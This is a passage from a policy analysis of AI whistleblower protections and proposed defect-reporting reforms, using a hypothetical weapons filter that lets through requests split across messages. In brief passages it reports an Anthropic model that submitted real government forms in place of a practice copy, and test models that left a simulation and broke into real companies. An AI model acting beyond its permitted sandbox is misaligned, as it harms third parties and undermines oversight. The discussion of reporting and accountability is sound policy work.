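The narrower text protects only the people who manage these risks. LawAI accepts that they are probably the best placed to judge the risks, so this limit should produce better-informed reports, which could matter to a state office with few AI specialists. Companies also have secrets worth protecting, and Bullock and Arnold warn that if a whistleblower law is too broad, disgruntled employees could hand important technical secrets to competitors.

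Concern about secrets is a good reason to limit who can receive a report, but a weaker reason to limit who can make one. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a leaky filter doesn't reveal any secrets to a competitor. In the filter example, the contractor also saw the bad results before the developer's own staff did.

### What the federal bill would add

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues write that a later version added the protection for contractors, so anyone relying on it should check the final wording.

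The bill would protect someone who reports:

- a breach of federal law related to AI;
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security; or
- a security weakness that could let a foreign power or someone else steal model weights or algorithmic secrets.

None of these requires 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read "substantial and specific" to require employees to wait for a catastrophe. The filter's failure in one language would meet this test more easily than California's, because an engineer could point to a measured miss rate and a particular way to exploit the failure. Highly speculative fears would probably not qualify.

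The bill described in Legisletter's *S. 1792* would protect a worker who reports to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, but not one who goes to the media or watchdog groups. A protected worker would have six years to bring a claim, and the company could not force her into private arbitration under a clause she had signed before the dispute. If she won, she could get her job back and double her lost pay.

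The bill also makes any contract that waives these rights unenforceable. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. Even without the bill, a court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people whether or not the company would win.

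Double back pay may not make up for what a senior researcher could lose. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The bill also offers no reward for reporting. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, an average of roughly $5 million each.

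### Why the bill had not passed by December 2026

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Earlier in September, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different bill by objecting. That bill would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models, and Paul argued that such a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His argument would not work well against the whistleblower bill, which places no requirements on a company's products.

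Open opposition to the whistleblower bill is hard to find. Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial resistance from industry by June 2025, and noted that even some libertarian-minded commentators supported protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's office said that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. The bill could still fail if the committee never finds time for it.

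In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not settled that bill by mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. A House package introduced in April includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

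Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That won't necessarily hurt the whistleblower bill, which has sponsors in both parties. One sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, is joining the House Democratic leadership.

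Congress could also weaken California's protections by accident. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would replace state rules on frontier AI with federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to the office of one of the bill's authors, the replaced rules would include the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even if SB 53's worker provisions survived, employees would have fewer state violations to report. The same office has since proposed letting states keep stronger rules.

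Advocates want more protection than either text provides. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out external evaluators and whistleblowers' families, for failing to guarantee confidentiality when someone reports to the state, and for not protecting public disclosure even in an emergency. Leaving out families matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, because someone might accept the risk to her own career but not to her husband's.

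### Protection in Europe and an invitation from New York

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports about breaches of the Act. That protection began on 2 August 2026. The directive covers a much wider group than SB 53, including former staff, self-employed contractors, people who work for suppliers, and whistleblowers' relatives who could suffer retaliation at work.

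The directive, too, protects only reports that concern a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking it. A European engineer might therefore be able to report a danger as a legal violation even if it would break no law in the United States.

The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report in any official EU language and stay anonymous even while answering follow-up questions. The tool helps someone reach the regulator safely, but protection from retaliation comes from the directive and the national laws that implement it. It is unsettled how much that protection would help a researcher whose job and employer are both in California.

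In September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. She cited cybersecurity, economic and broader safety risks. Advice to companies published by Mondaq lists laws she can use, including New York's data security law, the federal law against hacking and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act.

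The invitation gives workers a place to report but no new protection against losing their jobs. That protection comes from New York's existing employment law, which LawAI considers broader than California's because it covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law. Most of the powers James cited apply only when someone has broken the law, so she may be able to do little about a danger that is legal.

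### Four people and the same filter

Suppose four people know that the weapons filter misses one in 50 dangerous requests in the less common language. Three of them want to tell a government authority: a safety researcher at the developer, an engineer there who works on billing software, and a freelance tester hired by the developer's testing contractor. The fourth, another employee of the developer, tells an external evaluator instead. The table assumes that each person works where the law in question applies.

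| Person | California | Federal bill, if passed | EU directive | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Clear for a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, absent for a smaller lawful danger | Clear for a substantial and specific danger | Clear for a breach of the AI Act | Clear for a substantial and specific danger |
| Billing engineer | Clear for a breach of the law, unsettled for a catastrophic risk that breaks none | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |
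| Supplier's freelance tester | Absent, unless a court treats him as an employee | Unsettled | Clear for a breach of the AI Act | Unsettled, though the law covers some contractors |
| Employee who tells an external evaluator | Absent | Absent | Usually absent | Probably absent |

The billing engineer can improve her position in California by finding a breach of the law to report. If the company has told the public that the filter misses at most one request in 1,000, she could report that claim as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company could answer that it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but she only needs reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law. If the company has never made a claim about the filter, she may have only the danger itself to report, and her protection then depends on whether a court considers her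 a covered employee.

The freelance tester has the weakest position of the three who go to the authorities. SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers, and the testing contractor isn't one. If the tester were the contractor's employee in California, section 1102.5 should stop the contractor from dismissing him for reporting a breach of the law. But it would not stop the developer from switching to another contractor, and his boss might worry more about losing that business than about a fine.

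The fourth person may have told whoever understands the problem best, but an evaluator such as METR is neither a public authority nor her superior. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would face the same difficulty if they relied on their contacts with an outside researcher. If the fourth person's employer has authorised the conversation, she is doing her job, so written permission may protect her better than any of these laws.

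She could also go to California's Attorney General, and SB 53 would protect that report if she were a covered employee. The company could still say it dismissed her for talking to the evaluator earlier. Going to the Attorney General first would be safer, but the evaluator might then never hear about the filter. SB 53 provides for passing workers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention outside evaluators.

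## Which reforms would make AI defect reporting effective?

Each of the four people who knew about the leaky weapons filter had to weigh the danger against a job or a contract. The developer had the same test results and, in the United States, no duty to tell anyone. Six reforms would put more of that burden on companies and the government:

- a duty to report serious defects before they cause harm;
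- flow-down clauses that extend the duty to suppliers;
- written dissent that stays with the release decision and reaches the regulator;
- a confidential recipient for reports, separate from enforcement;
- personal duties for named officers; and
- a regulator with enough staff to sort reports and answer them.

Other industries have tried all six reforms in some form. Bills now before Congress would adopt parts of several, though they contain little about dissent.

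### Reporting a defect before anyone is hurt

Developers would have to report evidence that a product fails to meet a written safety claim, and any fault that could credibly lead to severe harm. The reporting period would start when someone first records the test result, whereas for car makers it starts when the company itself concludes that there is a defect. A developer that was still unsure after ten days would send an interim report, as a nuclear supplier must after 60 days.

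The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* comes fairly close to requiring defect reports. The bill would require certain developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. This would probably include a model that proved far better at hacking than its developer had said, even if nobody had misused it yet. It is less clear whether a weak filter would count.

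The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, keeps California's term "critical safety incident" but drops most of the harm requirements from its definition. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was injured. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit this definition much better than California's. The filter still would not fit, because nobody has stolen the model or lost control of it.

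Exceptions for testing can exclude many defects that a broad definition would otherwise cover. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) Developers find many defects in such tests, and the Hugging Face break-in began during one.

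Officials might receive too many trivial reports, and the number depends heavily on what triggers a report. Suppose five developers each test 200 safety claims a month with 2,000 requests per claim, and every product fails exactly at its claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. If developers had to report any observed failure rate above the limit, about 320 of the 1,000 tests would produce false alarms. If they had to report only when the whole 95% interval was above the limit, about 20 would. The stricter rule also misses more real defects, so a sensible compromise would be to require full reports for the 20 and one line each in a monthly list for the other 300.

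Some reports that look trivial are also worth having. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August, and the department processed none of them. This did almost no harm, but the models that broke into real companies during Irregular's tests had also strayed from a simulation onto the live internet.

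### Extending the duty to suppliers

A flow-down clause would require testing contractors, data vendors and cloud hosts to tell the developer about possible defects within a few days. In the Irregular case, such a clause could have required the warnings between customers, which instead depended on one company's discovery and another's goodwill.

Nuclear purchasers sometimes left the defect-reporting clause out of their orders, so an AI law should require suppliers to report defects whether or not the contract mentions it. The law should also override confidentiality terms that would stop a supplier from warning its other customers. The supplier wouldn't have to name the customer that found the fault.

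The FRONTIER bill would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers, and a subcontractor that did part of a verifier's work would take on all the verifier's duties for that part. The bill's reporting rules put no similar duty on a developer's own suppliers.

A five-person firm that labels training data can't analyse how a mislabelled batch might help someone make a weapon, and it shouldn't have to. Part 21 lets a supplier that can't evaluate a deviation pass it to its customer for evaluation. An AI rule could make this the normal arrangement, requiring the supplier to send its raw findings and keep proof that it sent them. The duty could also be limited to work that affects safeguards, testing or containment, which would exempt a firm that supplies office software to an AI company.

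### Attaching dissent to the release decision

Any employee or contractor with relevant knowledge could file a page or two explaining why they think a safety decision is wrong. A senior person would have to answer in writing. For an unreleased model, both documents would go to whoever approves the release, as a non-concurrence at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes to the officials who sign the disputed document. The developer would then send both documents to the regulator with its risk assessment. If the model was already in use, the developer would attach them to its next defect report.

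The dissent wouldn't block the release, which makes it weaker than some engineers would like but removes most of a company's reason to fear it. A manager who is confident in a decision would spend only an hour or two explaining it.

People may write less candidly if they know a regulator will read the result. GM's staff learned to avoid the word "defect" because of lawyers, and AI companies could similarly move their real arguments to phone calls. No rule can remove this serious risk, but this one can exempt ordinary drafts and chat messages and let the dissenter decide when an argument becomes a formal document. Managers couldn't stop her from putting her doubts in writing, even if they avoided recording their own.

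FRONTIER shows how a law might handle disagreement, although it does so for outside verifiers instead of staff. If a verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, these steps follow:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier reports to the developer and the Commerce Department | 7 days from its decision | 7 |
| The developer tells the verifier what it will do | 7 days from receiving the report | 14 |
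| The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | 7 days from receiving the answer | 21 |
| The developer sends its response and the opinion to Commerce | 21 days from receiving the report | 28 |

Officials would therefore see both sides within four weeks. The bill also gives verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing, whereas an engineer inside the company usually has more to lose by doing so than by keeping quiet. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has assessed proves unsafe, but it has a defence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

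### A recipient that cannot punish

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because it can't take away their licences. A similar system for AI would accept confidential reports from staff, contractors and outside researchers, remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub for reports of AI incidents, modelled on existing programmes in cybersecurity. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would also create a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

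Under FRONTIER, any member of the public could report a critical safety incident confidentially to Commerce. But the official in charge must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports, and those who did could sue over violations, so a worried engineer would have little reason to see this channel as separate from enforcement.

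A separate recipient cannot order a fix. For example, air traffic controllers complained for years about the approach to Teterboro without getting it fixed. Companies might also try to use a separate recipient to avoid their own duty to report. Keeping mandatory reporting to the regulator, and letting a confidential report protect only the person who sends it, would solve both problems. The FAA already makes this distinction between companies and individuals.

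Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA receives about 12,000 reports a month, so one pilot's account is easy to hide among them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A warning about "a developer's weapons filter" could identify one company and the four people there who saw the test. The organization receiving reports would sometimes have to delay a warning, or combine it with others, to protect its source. If the danger was urgent, it would have to ask the source before issuing the warning.

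### Someone who has to decide

Under Part 21, a director or responsible officer who knowingly fails to report a defect can be personally liable for a civil penalty. An AI law could likewise require each developer to name an officer who decides whether a fault is reportable and signs the decision. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a broader proposal from Representative Jayapal. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

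FRONTIER requires signatures from the outside auditor and the verifier. Its reporting sections don't require signatures from a developer's executives, who know more about the model than either.

Making an officer liable for defects she knows about gives her a reason to avoid learning about them, which is also a weakness of the nuclear rule. An AI rule should therefore require companies to send every disputed finding to the named officer, including those that conclude there is no defect. She would be liable for ignoring a finding or for running a process that kept findings from her, but not for an honest judgement that proves wrong. Without that last limit, she would probably report everything to protect herself.

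### Staff to read the reports and answer them

Defect reports are useful only if officials can read them in time. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a requirement to test before release binds only as far as the capacity of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allows.

The false-alarm figures above give a rough idea of the staff needed. If screening a report takes two hours and one report in 20 needs two weeks of work, 320 false alarms a month would occupy about 12 people full time, while 20 a month would occupy less than one. Real defects and reports from the public would add to both figures, but the office would still be small by federal standards. Recruiting people who understand the models may be harder than funding their salaries, because the same few companies also want to employ them.

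The regulator should also have to reply to reports. FRONTIER requires an official to review each developer's incident report but sets no deadline for a reply. Some railroad workers said they did not report problems because they expected nothing to change, and AI staff may well feel the same. A short reply within a week would show that somebody had read the report, even if it only asked for more data.

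Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The government's published practices for handling incidents during training are voluntary.

### What the bills would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three comprehensive frontier AI bills under consideration in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

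SAFE, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER would impose no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, has not formally joined the revised bill.

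Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

In the table, "none described" means that the published summaries and comparisons cited here mention no such provision.

| Reform | FRONTIER, July text | SAFE draft | MONITOR | Anthropic's draft |
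|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported before harm | Partly, through verifiers | Partly, through government evaluators | Partly, through approval before release | Partly, if an evaluator finds an imminent risk |
| Flow-down clauses | For verifiers' subcontractors | None described | None described | None described |
| Dissent visible to the regulator | The verifier's opinion | None described | None described | None described |
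| Separate confidential recipient | No, Commerce receives the reports and can share them with enforcers | None described | None described | None described, though it protects whistleblowers |
| Duties on named officers | Verifiers and auditors sign | None described | None described | None described |
| Staffed regulator | New office in Commerce, with fees for registration | New regulator with its own evaluators | New regulator that relies on outside verifiers | Commerce registers evaluators but can't set standards for them |

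SAFE also includes incident reporting and civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). How much the reporting adds will depend on how an incident is defined. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared FRONTIER's predecessor with the state laws and found that the draft didn't require an incident to involve actual harm but left out deception by a model, which the July bill restored.

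SAFE's evaluators might help dissenters more than the table suggests, because an engineer could take her worry to a government employee in the same building. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a federal authority. A government evaluator probably counts as one, but a private group such as METR or Apollo Research does not. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also wants truly independent monitors inside companies to evaluate and report risks. MONITOR would rely on private organisations for evaluations, so its protections would have to explicitly cover conversations with them.

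The 72-hour duty in Anthropic's draft also appears in the July version of FRONTIER in the U.S. House of Representatives, where it applies to a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Four misses by a filter would be unlikely to trigger either duty. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could also certify themselves, and they would be a poor source of early warnings if they were chosen for being easy to work with. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes a LawAI researcher's warning that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

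Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than FRONTIER's. Anthropic has said it will revise the language that would override state laws. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a newer outline that includes evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

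The voluntary White House accord relies on outside auditors, and the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. An auditor could check whether a company follows the six reforms, but hiring one doesn't put any of them in place.

In Carnegie's November review of California's law, Ziosi and co-authors treat the state's sorting of information about AI incidents as one of the early choices that will shape how it manages risks for years. They also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, which would give officials someone to consult when a developer and its engineers disagree.

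A reform's timing may matter as much as its content. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain because government is divided. States may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and all three of the main bills would let states go further than Congress.

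### The disputed filter result, day by day

Suppose all six reforms are in force and the filter is already in public use. The developer has claimed that the filter misses at most 1 dangerous request in 1,000. The days and deadlines below are illustrative.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The testing contractor records 4 misses in 2,000 requests. The reporting clock starts. |
| 2 | Under its flow-down clause, the contractor sends the developer the raw results, including the four requests. |
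| 3 | One engineer files a defect report inside the company. He notes that three of the four requests were split across two messages. |
| 6 | His colleague finishes the developer's evaluation. She concludes that the result could easily be chance and proposes a test of 10,000 requests. Their manager agrees and leaves the filter alone. |
| 7 | The first engineer files a written dissent. He supports the larger test but wants people to review split requests until it is finished. |
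| 9 | The named officer answers in writing. She accepts the temporary reviews and declines to withdraw the filter. |
| 10 | The developer sends the regulator an interim report with the evaluation, the dissent and the officer's answer. It warns deployers about split requests, and asks the vendor that labelled the filter's training data to check for gaps. |
| 15 | The regulator replies. It asks for the new results by day 25 and asks other developers whether their filters miss split requests. |
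| 24 | The larger test finds 20 misses in 10,000 requests. The claim is false by the usual standard. |
| 26 | The developer sends a final report with a date for the repair, corrects its public claim and updates the deployers and the vendor. |
| 33 | The regulator accepts the plan or asks for changes, and the engineer receives a copy of its answer. |

The regulator hears about the filter on day 10, while a nuclear supplier that used all the time Part 21 allows could wait until day 69 to give its first notice. By day 69, the developer in this example would have known for six weeks that its claim was false.

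The dissent leads to a practical measure two days after the engineer files it. The officer can decide whether a few weeks of extra reviews are worth the trouble without having to agree that the filter is defective, which would be much harder. The engineer's observation about split requests also reaches other developers. It might have stayed in a spreadsheet if the company had reported only the miss rate.

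The larger test could well have been inconclusive. If it had found 11 misses, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.20%, which would neither prove nor refute the claim. The developer could then close the case without finding a defect, but it would keep the dissent on file. The regulator could ask for a test made up entirely of split requests.

The procedure still depends on somebody starting it. If the engineer feared for his job on day 3, he could send his report to the confidential recipient, which would then ask the developer about the filter without naming him. His managers might still guess who sent it. A contractor that left the four requests out of its results would do more damage, because neither engineer would know what to look for.

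### Lawsuits, secrets and dangerous details

A report that a filter fails is useful to anyone suing the developer. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would make this problem worse in one respect. Companies would have a strong reason to prevent such actions, but also a reason to write vague reports about them.

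The FDA's approach to device makers is a fair compromise. Lawmakers could provide that a defect report is not an admission of fault but keep the test results and other underlying facts available to the courts, so injured people would lose very little. A company that files no report should not get this protection, so that staying silent is riskier than reporting.

FRONTIER exempts verifiers' reports from public records requests, which should keep competitors from obtaining them that way. It also allows only officials with a specific need to see incident reports. These protections make the risk of exposing trade secrets manageable, and a defect report seldom needs to include many of them. For example, the regulator has to know that a filter misses requests split into parts, but not how the developer trained the model.

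The exact requests that get past a model's safeguards are more dangerous. A government database of them would be a valuable target for spies and criminals. Developers could describe each weakness in their reports and keep the working examples on their own secure machines, where officials could inspect them. FRONTIER already lets developers require auditors to read some material on company premises. Inspecting examples this way is slower than receiving a file, but it lowers the risk of a leak that could help the people the safeguards are supposed to stop.

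### Reforms that pull against each other

Confidentiality makes people more willing to report, but it also stops the public from checking whether the regulator acts on the reports. FRONTIER would require Commerce to send Congress and the President an anonymised annual summary of incidents, the first by January 2028, but the provision doesn't require anyone to publish it. With so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may identify the company anyway.

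The regulator could publish every quarter how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them and how many defects remained unrepaired. Once a developer had fixed a defect and deployers had had time to update their products, the regulator could name the developer and describe the defect. It would leave out the dissenter's name unless she wanted it included. Companies would dislike being named, but car makers already face public recalls.

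Personal penalties could also deter written dissent, because an officer who could be fined for ignoring a warning might quietly discourage her staff from putting warnings in writing. Protection from retaliation helps against open punishment but not against subtle disapproval. The regulator could compare how many dissents each developer reports and question any large company that reports none.

Showing dissents to the regulator is similarly in tension with keeping the confidential recipient separate from it. A formal dissent goes to an agency that can penalise the company, so an engineer who does not want to start an investigation may choose the confidential route even when her evidence belongs in the release file. She should be free to use both. If she agrees, the recipient could also pass her technical findings to the regulator without her name, though a company can more easily dismiss an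 unsigned dissent.
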